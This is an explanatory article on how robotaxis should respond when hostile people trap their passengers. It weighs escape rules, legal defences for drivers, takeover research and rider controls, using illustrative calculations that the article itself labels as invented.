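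There is no good comparison with taxis either. It would have to include assaults by drivers on passengers, which cannot happen in a robotaxi, and attacks from outside, which a driver might be able to escape. It would also have to account for attacks that happen only because the car has no driver. Fulop's attacker was angry about robots and might have ignored an ordinary taxi. The egg-thrower in Denver drives a car registered to a company that supplies vehicles to Lyft drivers, so he may see Waymo as a threat to his living. Such hostility dates back to at least 1829, when, according to The Autopian, Luddites attacked a steam carriage carrying passengers from London to Bath.

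### Has any company changed its policy?

There is no public sign that Waymo has changed its policy since Fulop's ride. Its support staff gave Watson much the same answer in May, two months after the Times article, and Barmann wrote in July that the company had done little to address the problem. As of 2024, Waymo told passengers in immediate danger to "call 911 immediately from your phone" or press the emergency button in its app, which prompts support staff to contact the police.

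Riders can therefore call either 911 or support. In a fast-moving attack, it makes sense to call 911 first, because support may not move the car and will have to bring in the police anyway. Passengers travelling together can make both calls, as Fulop's group did.

Tesla has not said publicly whether its operators, who can drive a car slowly, would do so if an attacker were next to it. No other robotaxi company has announced a new policy for threatened riders in response to these cases. Waymo could at least tell people before they book that its staff may refuse to move the car while someone is standing close to it, which Fulop learned during the attack.

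## Should a driverless car ever move while a hostile person is close to it?

A company could choose among five broad rules for this situation. The strictest keeps the car still for as long as anyone hostile is near it. A looser rule lets the car leave by a clear path, including in reverse. A third lets it creep forward to prompt the person to step aside. The two loosest rules allow a move that the software would otherwise refuse, one if a remote operator orders it and the other if the rider does.

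| Rule | One person blocking the front | People on all sides |
|---|---|---|
| Never move | The car waits until the person leaves | The car waits until they all leave |
| Leave only by a clear path | The car reverses or steers round the person if there is room | The car waits until a gap opens |
| Creep forward | The person may step aside | A curious crowd may part, but determined attackers probably will not |
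| Move on a remote operator's authority | The operator chooses a way out and can accept a smaller gap than the software would | The operator can push through slowly, at the risk of hitting someone |
| Move on the rider's authority | The car may leave sooner, but the rider may not see who is behind it | A frightened rider can decide to push through |

Waymo's practice seems to fall between the first two rules. Its staff told Doug Fulop that they would not direct the car to drive away while someone was standing near it, but the car drove off by itself once his attacker had moved away.

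A clear-path rule would help some riders more than others. The men who harassed Amina Green stood in front of her car at a red light, so it could have reversed only if no traffic was behind it. Fulop's attacker went from window to window, and a car programmed to pass closer to him might have got away sooner. Five people on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's car. It would have had to push through them, and they could then have chased it.

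### Leaving by a clear path

Reversing away from someone in front of the car is the easiest escape to justify, because it increases the distance between the car and the person from the start. The car needs a good view behind it and enough room to turn or keep going.

A driverless car escaping from an attacker may also have to damage something, for example by knocking over a bin or scraping a bollard. On 17 November 2026 a Waymo car that had stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego reversed through a lowered crossing barrier to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. The barrier broke, but no train hit the car.

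German guidance supports that choice. In 2016 the country's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, made up of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives, to draw up ethical rules. Rule 7 of its *Report* (2017) requires cars to accept damage to property if this prevents injury to people.

Driving onto the pavement is harder to justify. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked whether driverless cars should ever do it. Of 124 respondents, 56 per cent would allow it so that an emergency vehicle could pass and 52 per cent to avoid a collision, but only 37 per cent to keep traffic moving. One transport body wanted a limit of about 5 km/h. A research centre warned that at higher speeds a car's sensors might miss people coming out of buildings and gardens.

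The commissions did not ask specifically about escaping an attacker. But respondents were more willing to let a car drive on the pavement for safety than for convenience. Many would therefore probably accept a car crossing an empty pavement at walking pace to get its riders away from someone with a knife.

### Playing chicken with a car that always yields

A clear-path rule does not help if the people outside keep blocking the path, which they can easily do if they know the car will always stop for them.

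In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, analysed a milder version of this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. He considered how people and driverless cars would behave when one had to give way to the other, and compared this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

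The table gives a simple version with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is the person's payoff and the second is the car's.

| | Car waits | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Person steps back | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Person stays in front | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

If the car always waits, the person does better by staying in front, which gains 1, than by stepping back, which gains 0. But staying also risks a loss of 100 if the car might go. With these numbers, stepping back is better once the chance of the car going exceeds 1 per cent.

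Human drivers create that small chance without meaning to. Millard-Ball wrote in his summary of the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), that pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority, because a driver might be drunk or inattentive. He noted that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than lose. A driverless car cannot do this, so pedestrians can step out in front of it with little fear.

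Someone crossing a road wants to save a few seconds, but an attacker may want to rob or terrify the people inside the car. Suppose that keeping the car still is worth 20 to him instead of 1. The car would then have to drive forward about 17 per cent of the time before he did better by stepping back. A threat that works on ordinary pedestrians might not deter a determined attacker, and one large enough to deter him would be extremely dangerous to anyone who misjudged it.

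### Do people really exploit careful cars?

People can make a driverless car stop by getting in front of it. In September 2026 Carscoops' *PSA* described a video of a man hiding behind a pole and jumping out in front of a Tesla Cybercab. He kept trying to provoke the car, and it stopped every time. A man in Denver who has reportedly blocked Waymo cars about 30 times relies on the same behaviour.

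It is less clear how many people would do this. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to automated lorries, reviews earlier research with conflicting results. In an Australian survey of 493 people, respondents were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated car than a human-driven one. But when 60 people in France crossed a virtual street, they hesitated in front of automated cars and took longer to cross. The survey measured only what people said they would do, and the French participants may have been cautious because the cars were unfamiliar. Either group might behave differently after seeing such cars stop every day.

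In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) simulated games between pedestrians and cars programmed to avoid accidents. They concluded that cities might need new traffic regulations to manage these encounters.

Others have tried changing the car. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a real vehicle that did not always give way. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of it 20 times. The software treated each encounter as a series of small games of chicken, choosing at every step whether to keep going at full speed or slow down. The vehicle was more likely to slow as it and the pedestrian got closer, but it was never certain to. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, participants had to take small steps, and a person on board could cut the power.

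The pedestrian eventually won in 57 per cent of the 572 recorded moments when the two were on course to collide. This figure is a poor guide to real streets, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. A more useful result is that pedestrians do respond to a vehicle that might not stop. They became more likely to yield as they approached it, and usually did so before reaching the collision point.

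However, the participants did not seem very afraid of the vehicle. The model fitted their behaviour best if a collision was only as bad as losing three seconds. People would normally give up far more time than that to avoid being hit by a car. Soni and Fox suggest that participants trusted the person on board to stop the vehicle, or were responding to the discomfort of it coming too close. Three crossings ended in emergency stops, and those participants said afterwards they had deliberately been testing the safety operator. A hostile person could test a robotaxi in the same way.

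### Creeping forward and the credible threat

Charles Fox, one of the two researchers, had already argued for this approach in the British consultation. The commissions asked whether a car should ever "edge through" pedestrians, at some risk of injuring anyone who refused to move. Fox answered that a vehicle would make no progress unless it could credibly threaten to hit people or penalise them in some other way. He compared this with nuclear deterrence, where the threat matters even though it would very rarely be carried out.

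According to the analysis of responses that the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart published in 2019, about 60 of the 125 people and organisations that answered were strongly against letting a driverless car edge through people, and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. Some opponents pointed out that deaf or blind people might not notice the car, and that wheelchair users might be unable to get out of its way. The British developer Wayve, which supported the idea, thought edging through would probably be necessary in most city centres.

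One respondent, the Freight Transport Association, would accept a car edging through people who were already moving, because they could get past it, but not through people who were standing still. Another, Apollo Vehicle Safety, distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately touching them, which it thought would probably never be acceptable.

Apollo's distinction makes creeping much safer but also much less effective, because a car that always stops before contact can't force anyone to move. Creeping is still a reasonable way to ask people to move, and it might work on a tourist taking photographs or a group too busy talking to notice the car. It is a poor way to escape from someone who wants to keep the car there, since an attacker who knows about the limit can ignore it.

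Respondents also suggested gentler ways of clearing a path, including a warning message, increasingly loud alerts and, "for the sake of provoking debate", a spray of water. A recorded warning is easy to play and harmless, so it makes sense to try it first. Water might drive away a prankster, but it could further provoke someone who is already angry.

Prosecution could deter people without making the car dangerous. In the payoff table, even a modest fine would cancel the gain from standing in front of a car, if the police enforced it. Several respondents proposed a new offence of obstructing automated vehicles and noted that the cars would record the evidence. Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, opposed new laws that would stop people crossing where they wished. Limiting the offence to deliberate obstruction would address much of that objection, though the offence would not help riders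 during an attack.

### Reasons to stay put

Someone who seems hostile may be trying to protect others. A man banging on the window could be warning the riders that a child is lying behind the car. A woman standing in front of the car and shouting might be keeping it away from an injured cyclist. A remote operator who starts watching partway through, perhaps without sound, could easily mistake either for an attacker.

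Human drivers can also mistake police for attackers. In *R v Conway* (1988), a driver fled recklessly at great speed from plain-clothes police officers who were following him by car. An attacker had recently tried to shoot his passenger, and the driver feared another attempt.

Even when the threat is real, moving the car can injure the wrong person. Onlookers may be standing behind it, or someone may be underneath, as in the 2023 Cruise crash. In the English case *Regina v Cairns* (1999), a group of youths surrounded a car and one threw himself onto the bonnet. The driver felt threatened and drove off, injuring him. The men who attacked Sherman Watson's robotaxi also climbed on it, and could have fallen under the wheels if it had moved.

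Staying put is much easier to justify while the doors and windows keep attackers out. They did so for Fulop and for the San Francisco rider threatened with a knife, but Barmann reported that vandals were shattering the windscreen in front of Watson. Cameras may help to identify attackers later, but they don't protect passengers once a window breaks. The decision to move should therefore depend as much on the strength of the glass as on the attacker's behaviour.

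### False reports by riders

Letting riders order the car to escape would create another danger, because the person inside may be the aggressor. Someone could start a fight on the pavement, get into a robotaxi and report that the other person was attacking. Riders might also lie to get through a protest or a picket line, or to see what the car would do.

A reader commenting on The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* asked whether someone who got into a robotaxi with a stolen phone could use the car as a weapon. A thief can already do this with an ordinary car, but he has to drive it himself, where people can see him. If a robotaxi moved on request, he could claim that he had only asked for help.

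Honest riders can also be wrong, because they may be frightened, drunk or unable to see past the person at the window. A company should therefore treat a rider's report as a reason to check the cameras immediately, not as permission to drive at someone. A false report can do little harm if the car leaves only by a clear path.

A remote operator could check the report before authorising anything riskier, but Koopman told Gazetteer SF that a call-centre worker would probably take longer to understand the scene than the rider could safely wait. He thought a team of highly skilled crisis specialists with full driving control in an emergency might be a better solution. He also said that a human driver does more than drive and is effectively "the captain of the ship", a role that nobody fills in a robotaxi.

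Such a team would need direct video and sound, a way to speak to people inside and outside the car, and enough staff to answer immediately. Its members would also need to know who was responsible if they hit someone, a question that Koopman said the industry was not ready to answer.

### What the law allows a human driver

A driver who hurts someone while escaping an attack may be able to rely on self-defence or necessity. Self-defence covers reasonable force against the attacker to protect oneself or another person. Necessity can excuse a driver who breaks the law to avoid a serious danger, for example by speeding or driving on the pavement. English courts usually treat necessity as duress of circumstances.

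The English case closest to Fulop's is *Regina v Willer (Mark Edward)*, from 1986. A gang of 20 to 30 youths surrounded Willer's car in a narrow road, banged on it and threatened to kill him. One got in through a rear door and attacked a passenger. Willer drove slowly onto the pavement and escaped through a small gap into the front of a shopping precinct.

In *Willer*, the trial judge would not allow a defence of necessity, and Willer was convicted of reckless driving. He received ten penalty points but no further punishment. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because a defence of duress should have been available. Willer had escaped slowly through a gap in the crowd, much as a clear-path rule might allow a driverless car to do.

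According to *Conway*, the defence applies to reckless driving only if the driver was trying to avoid death or serious injury to himself or someone else. Fulop's attacker was threatening to kill him, so an English court might well have excused a driver who broke the rules of the road to get him away. It would be much less likely to excuse one who did so because two men were demanding Green's phone number.

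Under *Martin*, courts ask whether the driver reasonably believed that there was good cause to fear death or serious injury, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness might have done the same. If a defendant raises the defence, the prosecution has to disprove it (*Director of Public Prosecutions v Mullally*, 2006). A reasonable mistake does not rule out the defence. The Court of Appeal quashed Conway's conviction, although his pursuers were police, because the jury should have had the chance to consider the defence.

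The driver must also have had no other reasonable way to escape. *Crown Prosecution Service v Brown* (2007) discusses a drink-driving case in which attackers hit and kicked a man's car outside a pub. He drove away to escape but continued home, a journey of more than a mile. Necessity might justify leaving the car park, but a driver cannot rely on it after the danger has passed.

Self-defence can justify killing an attacker in an extreme case, but duress cannot excuse murder or attempted murder, as the Court of Appeal of Jamaica noted when it considered the English cases. American states have their own versions of both defences, and self-defence there also generally requires a reasonable fear of imminent harm and a proportionate response.

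### Why these defences do not suit a rule written in advance

These defences allow for the pressure people act under. A frightened driver has a few seconds to choose, and a court later asks whether the choice was reasonable. An engineer writing a rule for thousands of cars has months to think and faces no danger, but cannot know who will be standing in front of the car.

The German commission made a similar point in rule 8, using the example of a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others. Under German law this would be unlawful, but the driver would not necessarily be blameworthy. The commission argued that courts reach such judgements afterwards by looking at the particular circumstances, and that it is hard to turn them into general instructions for a machine.

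The defences also depend on what somebody believed. Software may estimate a 70 per cent chance that a man is hostile, but it is not afraid of him, and its engineers have never seen him. A remote operator fits the law better, because an operator can see the scene and reasonably believe that someone is about to kill the riders, and both defences cover protecting another person. That is a good reason to let a trained person decide in the hardest cases.

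A company would also struggle to show that it had no alternative. It can fit tougher windows, avoid certain streets late at night, and employ enough staff to answer emergency calls quickly. If it has done none of this, a court might reasonably ask why its cars had to drive towards people instead.

The German rules would allow a driverless car to do less than a human driver may in self-defence. The commission held that it is always wrong for an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure anyone, even to save others. Rule 9 adds that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. This rule clearly protects an onlooker behind the car, but it protects an attacker less clearly because he created the danger himself. The commission was writing about accidents and did not consider deliberate attacks.

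The commission did not expect riders to sacrifice themselves, and wrote that protecting oneself does not automatically come second to protecting innocent people. It also allowed general programming that reduces injuries, provided that the programming lowers the risk to every road user equally. An escape rule would be unlikely to meet that condition, because it protects riders by increasing the risk to people on foot. Leaving by a clear path comes much closer to meeting it, since this adds little risk for anyone.

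Companies should not settle these questions in private. The Autopian argues that the public should decide what behaviour is acceptable and that every company should have to follow the same rules. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted guidance on programming to be public and reviewed by an independent body. Publishing a rule might help attackers exploit it, but they can already learn how the cars behave by standing in front of one. Exact distances and camera blind spots could stay confidential.

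### An invented example

A simple calculation can help to show when moving is worth the risk. Suppose a man is standing by the front corner of a stopped robotaxi at night and hitting the bonnet. The riders say he wants to kill them, and the car could creep past him. Moving reduces the total expected harm if:

p × a × A > m × M

Here p is the chance that the threat is real, a is how much moving would reduce the riders' risk of injury if the threat is real, and m is the chance that moving would injure someone outside the car. A and M are the severities of the injuries inside and outside the car.

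Suppose both kinds of injury are equally severe, a is 0.02 and m is 0.005. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the threat is real, moving prevents an expected 0.01 injuries and causes an expected 0.005, so the car should move. If the chance is 10 per cent, moving prevents an expected 0.002 injuries and causes an expected 0.005, so the car should stay. At 25 per cent, moving prevents as many expected injuries as it causes.

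Different ways of moving give very different results. These figures are also invented, and again assume equally severe injuries.

| Situation | Cut in riders' risk (a) | Risk to people outside (m) | Moving is better if the chance of a real threat exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing down an empty street | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 2.5 per cent |
| Creeping past one person | 0.02 | 0.005 | 25 per cent |
| Pushing through a group while the windows hold | 0.02 | 0.05 | Never |
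| Pushing through a group after a window breaks | 0.2 | 0.05 | 25 per cent |

On these numbers, a car should reverse down an empty street even if the threat is probably a misunderstanding, but while its windows are intact it should not push through a group, even one that is certainly a threat. A broken window changes the answer because the riders then have much more to gain from leaving.

The formula also shows how false reports increase the harm from moving. Suppose that riders make 100 reports and only 10 are genuine. If the car crept past someone every time, it would prevent an average of 0.2 injuries to riders and cause 0.5 to people outside. Now suppose an operator correctly rejects 80 of the 90 false reports and wrongly rejects one of the genuine ones. The car would move 19 times, preventing 0.18 injuries and causing about 0.1. But if the check took so long that moving did only half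 as much good, it would prevent only 0.09 injuries, which would no longer outweigh those it caused.

No company has published the figures needed to replace these guesses. The real figures would also change once people learned the rule. Some attackers might leave a car alone if they knew it could drive away, while others might attack it faster or bring a second car to block it.

The formula gives everyone's injuries the same weight, although an attacker, unlike an onlooker, is responsible for the danger. Most people would accept a greater risk to a man breaking a window than to someone walking past, and self-defence law makes a similar distinction. A company could give the attacker's injuries less weight, but only if its staff could tell him apart from everyone else nearby.

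If a company publishes its rule, riders can decide whether to accept it before they get in. People on the pavement have no chance to consent, which is a good reason to give their safety more weight than the formula does.

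## Can passengers take control, and should they be able to?

Riders in Waymo, Tesla and Zoox cars can call support, open the doors and ask the car to stop, but none of the companies lets them drive. The table shows what each company offers. Its Tesla entry is for the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel.

| | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the ride early | "Pull over" on the screen or in the app | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app, or an overhead Stop button | "Pull Over" on the screen, which support then confirms |
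| Call for help | Screen, app or phone | Screen, app or phone | Screen, phone or overhead button, and the app in some cities |
| Change the destination | Screen or app | App | The rider manual describes no way to do this |
| Get out | Open the door after the car stops | Screen or door lever | Screen, support or an emergency handle |
| Drive | Against the rules | No wheel or pedals | No driving controls |

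A Waymo car takes into account parking laws, open kerb space and other road users when choosing where to pull over, according to Waymo's January 2026 safety plan. Support usually answers calls and chats within 60 seconds.

Under the plan, the screen or app may also prompt riders to honk or to signal an urgent need for help when hostile people are outside. Yet Sherman Watson, whose car two men attacked that May, reportedly had no way to sound the horn. Perhaps the prompt did not appear. A permanent on-screen horn button would avoid this problem.

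Tesla gives riders one much stronger control, the door lever. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), riders can pull it fully upwards if they are in imminent danger or the car does not stop after a request. This releases the door and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can, although at highway speed it may pull over instead. Tesla warns that using the lever without an immediate danger could cause a fatal accident. The lever might have helped Elliot Slade, whose Waymo car sped through a construction zone. It would have made things worse for Doug Fulop, because it opens the door and his attacker was standing outside.

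According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), when riders ask to stop, support staff speak to them to confirm the request before the car pulls over. The overhead emergency button calls Zoox, not 911. If riders cannot reach support and have to get out, they can open the doors with a handle beside the seats. Confirmation prevents accidental stops, but it also makes stopping depend on a working connection and an available agent.

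### What happens if a rider sits behind the wheel?

Waymo's current service includes cars with ordinary driving controls, but the company forbids riders to sit in the driver's seat or touch the wheel, pedals or gear shifter. It may suspend the accounts of people who break its rules. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* similarly prohibit riders in cars with a wheel from sitting in the front-left seat or trying to take control, and Tesla may also suspend riders who post videos of themselves doing so.

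A driverless car does not necessarily stop when a passenger sits in the driver's seat. InsideEVs' *Woman Sits In Front Seat Of Waymo* describes a video in which a passenger sat behind the wheel with her hands off the controls while the car kept driving through the city. A Waymo representative then intervened over the speakers.

InsideEVs' *‘Resisting The Urge’* reports that a Waymo car's controls do not work while the software is driving, and that the car should come to a safe stop and alert support if a rider interferes with the wheel. Notebookcheck reports that Tesla's Model Y robotaxi pulls over if someone nudges the wheel too many times. A rider who grabbed the wheel to escape an attacker would therefore probably make the car stop or keep it stationary.

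These are choices the companies have made, since a Waymo car can switch to manual driving. If a car cannot continue, Waymo sends a roadside worker to get into the driver's seat and drive the passengers to their destination. Waymo can also authorise police to drive its cars.

The question is harder for the Cybercab and Zoox's car, which have no steering wheel to unlock. Zoox's car has four seats facing each other, and its front and back look the same. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (July 2026) reported that American regulators were clearing the way for such cars and might eventually allow them to omit brake pedals.

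A car without a steering wheel can still have manual controls. *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (Tsui, 2026) describes touchscreen controls for driving the Cybercab in an emergency. *Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals* (TechSpot, 2026) discusses a video in which a control panel fills half the screen and a camera view fills the other half. Tesla's instructions to riders do not mention the joystick, so it is presumably for staff or emergency crews. *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Texas firefighters asked federal regulators to require a steering wheel in self-driving cars.

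### The wrong route in Santa Monica

A Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, took a wrong route and its passengers could not override it, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunction Causes Passenger Distress in Santa Monica*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents. The passengers became distressed and got out in the street. The entry is a short machine-written summary and does not specify whether they asked the car to pull over, tried to change the destination or spoke to support.

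The passengers in Santa Monica could leave the car but could not correct its route. Being able to leave is often enough when a car takes a wrong turn, because passengers on a quiet street can get out and walk or call another car. On a fast road, getting out could be far more dangerous than staying in a car on the wrong route.

Ending the ride is also a poor response to an attack. Fulop's car had already stopped and he needed it to leave, so a request to pull over would have achieved nothing. Changing the destination would not have helped either, because the software would still have waited for the man to move. In that situation, the only useful addition to riders' existing controls is control over the car's movement.

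Slade needed the car to slow down and leave the construction zone. He could have used a reliable stop command without knowing how to drive, so giving riders a steering wheel would be an unnecessarily risky way to solve that problem.

### The case for letting riders drive

A rider sees the street directly, with no network delay, and was there when the trouble started, while a remote operator joins partway through. If a man walks from the front of the car round to the side, the rider may be the first to notice that the road ahead is clear.

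However, a rider in the back of a dark car may be unable to see a person crouching by the front wheel. The driver's seat, with its mirrors and view over the bonnet, may be the best place to judge whether the car can move, but to reach it the rider would have to climb between the seats or get out beside the attacker.

The rider also faces a physical risk that a support agent telling them to wait does not, which is a fair reason to give riders a say. But a car that drives off could hit people on the pavement, and a frightened rider has little reason to put those people's safety first.

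Local control has a clearer advantage when the data link fails. On 19 April 2026 a rider in Dallas posted videos of a Tesla robotaxi that had missed its exit and was trying to pull over on a highway. A support agent joined remotely, but the connection broke within seconds, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*. A remote operator cannot help a car that has lost its connection, but a physical control inside the car could still work if it did not need the company's permission.

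In 2016 Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan surveyed 618 American drivers about fully self-driving cars, and 94.5 per cent wanted a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls, so that a person could take over. The survey is weak evidence about robotaxi riders today, because almost none of the drivers had used the technology and people may want control more in a car they own than in a taxi. It also did not test whether they would use the controls well.

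Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* criticises Waymo's existing tools because nearly all of them are indirect. The criticism is accurate, since calling 911, calling support and changing the destination all depend on someone or something else acting in time.

### Who would be taking the wheel?

Robotaxis are especially useful to people who should not or cannot drive. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California among the supporters of Waymo's request to expand in the state. Many of the responses to the request praised the service for reducing drunk driving or helping people with disabilities. A takeover feature open to every passenger would let people take control even if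 they were drunk or unable to drive safely.

Waymo bans drinking in the car, but people can still get in drunk. Several riders have also fallen asleep. A rider who wakes to shouting and banging may not know which street the car is on, let alone whether it is safe to drive away.

Some riders are children, who might misuse a working steering wheel. Waymo offers accounts that let teenagers aged 13 to 17 ride without an adult in the Phoenix and Nashville areas (Waymo, *Fully autonomous FAQs*). In California, riders under 18 must travel with an adult, but the rule does not always work. *Teens seen hanging out of Waymo in busy Santa Monica traffic* (Suter, 2026) describes photographs of boys sitting on the open window ledges of a moving Waymo car in June. A witness thought the boys in the back were about 15 and the one in the front about 10.

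Even a sober, licensed adult might not know whether they or the software is driving. A rider might let go of the wheel, thinking the software is steering again, when the car is only rolling straight. Or they might press the accelerator while the software is still in control, get no response and press harder just as the car hands over. Designers can reduce this confusion by requiring a single clear action for the handover, announcing it loudly and keeping the car still until it is complete. But these measures take time, and people notice less when they are afraid.

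An emergency button that unlocked the controls would also help thieves, who would need only to book a ride. The Los Angeles Times has reported attempts to get into a Waymo car's driver's seat and speed off, according to Motor1's *Man Climbs Into Waymo’s Driver’s Seat. Then He Gets A Call*. Stealing a car would be a poor way to make money, because the company can track it and might be able to stop it. But that would not deter someone who wanted to use the car as a weapon.

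Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. If a rider takes over and hits someone, the company will say the rider was driving. It may also question why a rider didn't take over before the car hit someone. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A passenger with an emergency button could easily end up in that position. This is a reason for clear liability rules, but it doesn't prove that the button would be unsafe.

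### How quickly can people start driving again?

Researchers have studied takeovers for years, mostly because some automated cars require the person in the driver's seat to resume driving when prompted. In an influential early experiment, *Take Over!* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave distracted drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less warning reacted sooner but generally drove worse, so reaction speed is a poor measure of how safe a takeover is.

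After automation switches off, drivers can need about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. Natasha Merat and colleagues measured this in another simulator, in *Transition to manual* (2014), by switching off the automation either at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers steered more steadily when the handover was predictable, but they took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise in both conditions.

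The time people need to take control also varies greatly when nobody hurries them. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over at 70 mph on a simulated motorway with no emergency (*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2017). The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They typically took about four and a half seconds when they had been watching the road and about six when they had been reading. A car at 70 mph would travel about 800 metres during the slowest takeover.

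Much of the variation in takeover time depends on the situation. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had practised a takeover earlier in the experiment, and when they were not holding a device or looking at another task. Robotaxi riders are often looking at a phone, and very few would have practised a takeover.

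In a later study, conducted on public roads rather than in a simulator, Linda Pipkorn, Marco Dozza and Emma Tivesten observed 30 people in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver (*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests*, 2022). When the car asked participants to take over, they first looked away from the road towards the instruments. Their attention to the road ahead took more than 15 seconds to return to its level in ordinary driving. This delay matters in an attack because the rider would probably look for the button first.

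Alcohol makes takeovers worse. In *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance* (2018), Katharina Wiedemann and colleagues tested 36 drivers with a placebo and at blood alcohol levels of 0.05 and 0.08 per cent. At 0.08 per cent, the legal limit in most American states, drivers took longer to resume driving and controlled the car less well. The effects at 0.05 per cent were smaller and less certain.

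### Do these results apply to someone in the back seat?

The participants in these experiments were drivers who were already behind the wheel and knew that the car might signal them to take over. A back-seat rider has none of these advantages and would first have to reach the controls. A rider in a moving car would therefore almost certainly need longer to take over than these drivers did.

Slade estimated that his car was in the construction zone for about 20 seconds. Even if he had been in the driver's seat with the controls unlocked, the car might have left the zone before his steering became steady. He could have braked much sooner, which is another reason to give passengers a stop command rather than a steering wheel.

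These results are less relevant to a stationary car. Someone who takes over at a standstill can look round, find the brake and choose when to go. The attack on Fulop lasted about six minutes, so a 30-second delay would have mattered little. The dangers would have been panic, an unfamiliar car and a man moving around outside it, none of which these experiments tested. A useful study would put ordinary passengers in a stopped robotaxi, stage a threat outside, and measure how often they hit a dummy pedestrian while getting away. Researchers would have to take care not to traumatise the participants, which may be why such studies are hard to find.

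### A safer average and a rare emergency

Supporters of the current design can cite a strong safety record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found in 2026 that robotaxis had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports a 95 per cent reduction, but only for serious crashes, whereas police-reportable crashes include many minor ones. Both figures suggest that the software is much safer than an average driver.

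This is a very good reason to stop riders from taking over in ordinary traffic. If human drivers have 100 crashes over the same distance in which robotaxis have 32, handing the driving to a person roughly triples crashes. A rider who has just been reading messages may well do worse than the average driver. Companies would be right to refuse a rider who wanted to drive only because the car seemed slow.

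But these statistics compare robotaxis with human drivers. The relevant comparison for emergencies is between a robotaxi that riders can move in an emergency and the same robotaxi without that feature. A car could leave its passengers beside a man with a knife and still have a perfect crash record. Fulop's ride would not appear in the crash figures, because there was no crash.

Waymo's comparison is also limited because, according to the company's safety plan, its benchmarks for human crashes cover surface streets, not freeways. The comparison is therefore little help in judging a freeway ride like Slade's, or the repeated failures that led California to bar Waymo from the state's freeways.

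In the opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Gleb Tsipursky (2026) accepts that a robotaxi may be safer than a human on an average road but asks what it will do when things get unruly. The concern is realistic, because Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations that they have no script to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

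Rare emergencies do not automatically justify a takeover feature, because riders could also use it needlessly on ordinary trips. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that one ride in a million involves a serious attack, and that driving away cuts the riders' chance of injury from 15 to 5 per cent. The feature then prevents 0.1 injuries per million rides. If one ride in 10,000 leads to a needless takeover, and one needless takeover in 500 injures somebody, the feature also causes 0.2 injuries per million rides. It therefore does more harm than good, even though it works well in an attack. Now suppose that the controls work only in a stationary car and after an operator's approval, and that this cuts needless takeovers from 100 to 5 per million rides. Those takeovers would cause 0.01 injuries, and the feature would still prevent 0.05 even if the wait for approval halved its benefit.

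### Smaller powers for riders

A company could give riders more influence without giving them full control. The table compares three ways to do it with an ordinary takeover.

| Option | Could it outrun someone on foot? | Does it need a data link? | Who could use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "leave now" button | Yes, if the software finds a clear path | Not necessarily | Almost anyone |
| Manual control from a standstill at walking speed | No | Not necessarily | People who can see and steer |
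| Manual driving after an operator's approval | Yes | Yes | Licensed drivers, in cars with suitable controls |
| Manual driving at any time | Yes | No | Anyone who can reach the controls |

A "leave now" button would let riders signal that they feel unsafe and want to go. The car could then stop waiting for a late passenger, abandon a pick-up, reverse away from a person in front or drive to a busy, well-lit place. It would still not drive at anybody. At the same time, it could alert an operator and sound the horn. A false alarm would usually only annoy somebody or waste the operator's time.

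Waymo already has something similar for a much milder problem. Riders who have reached their drop-off point can press "Pull ahead" to move on to the next suitable place, for convenience or safety, and can look at the new location before accepting it. An emergency version should skip that step and work anywhere on the trip.

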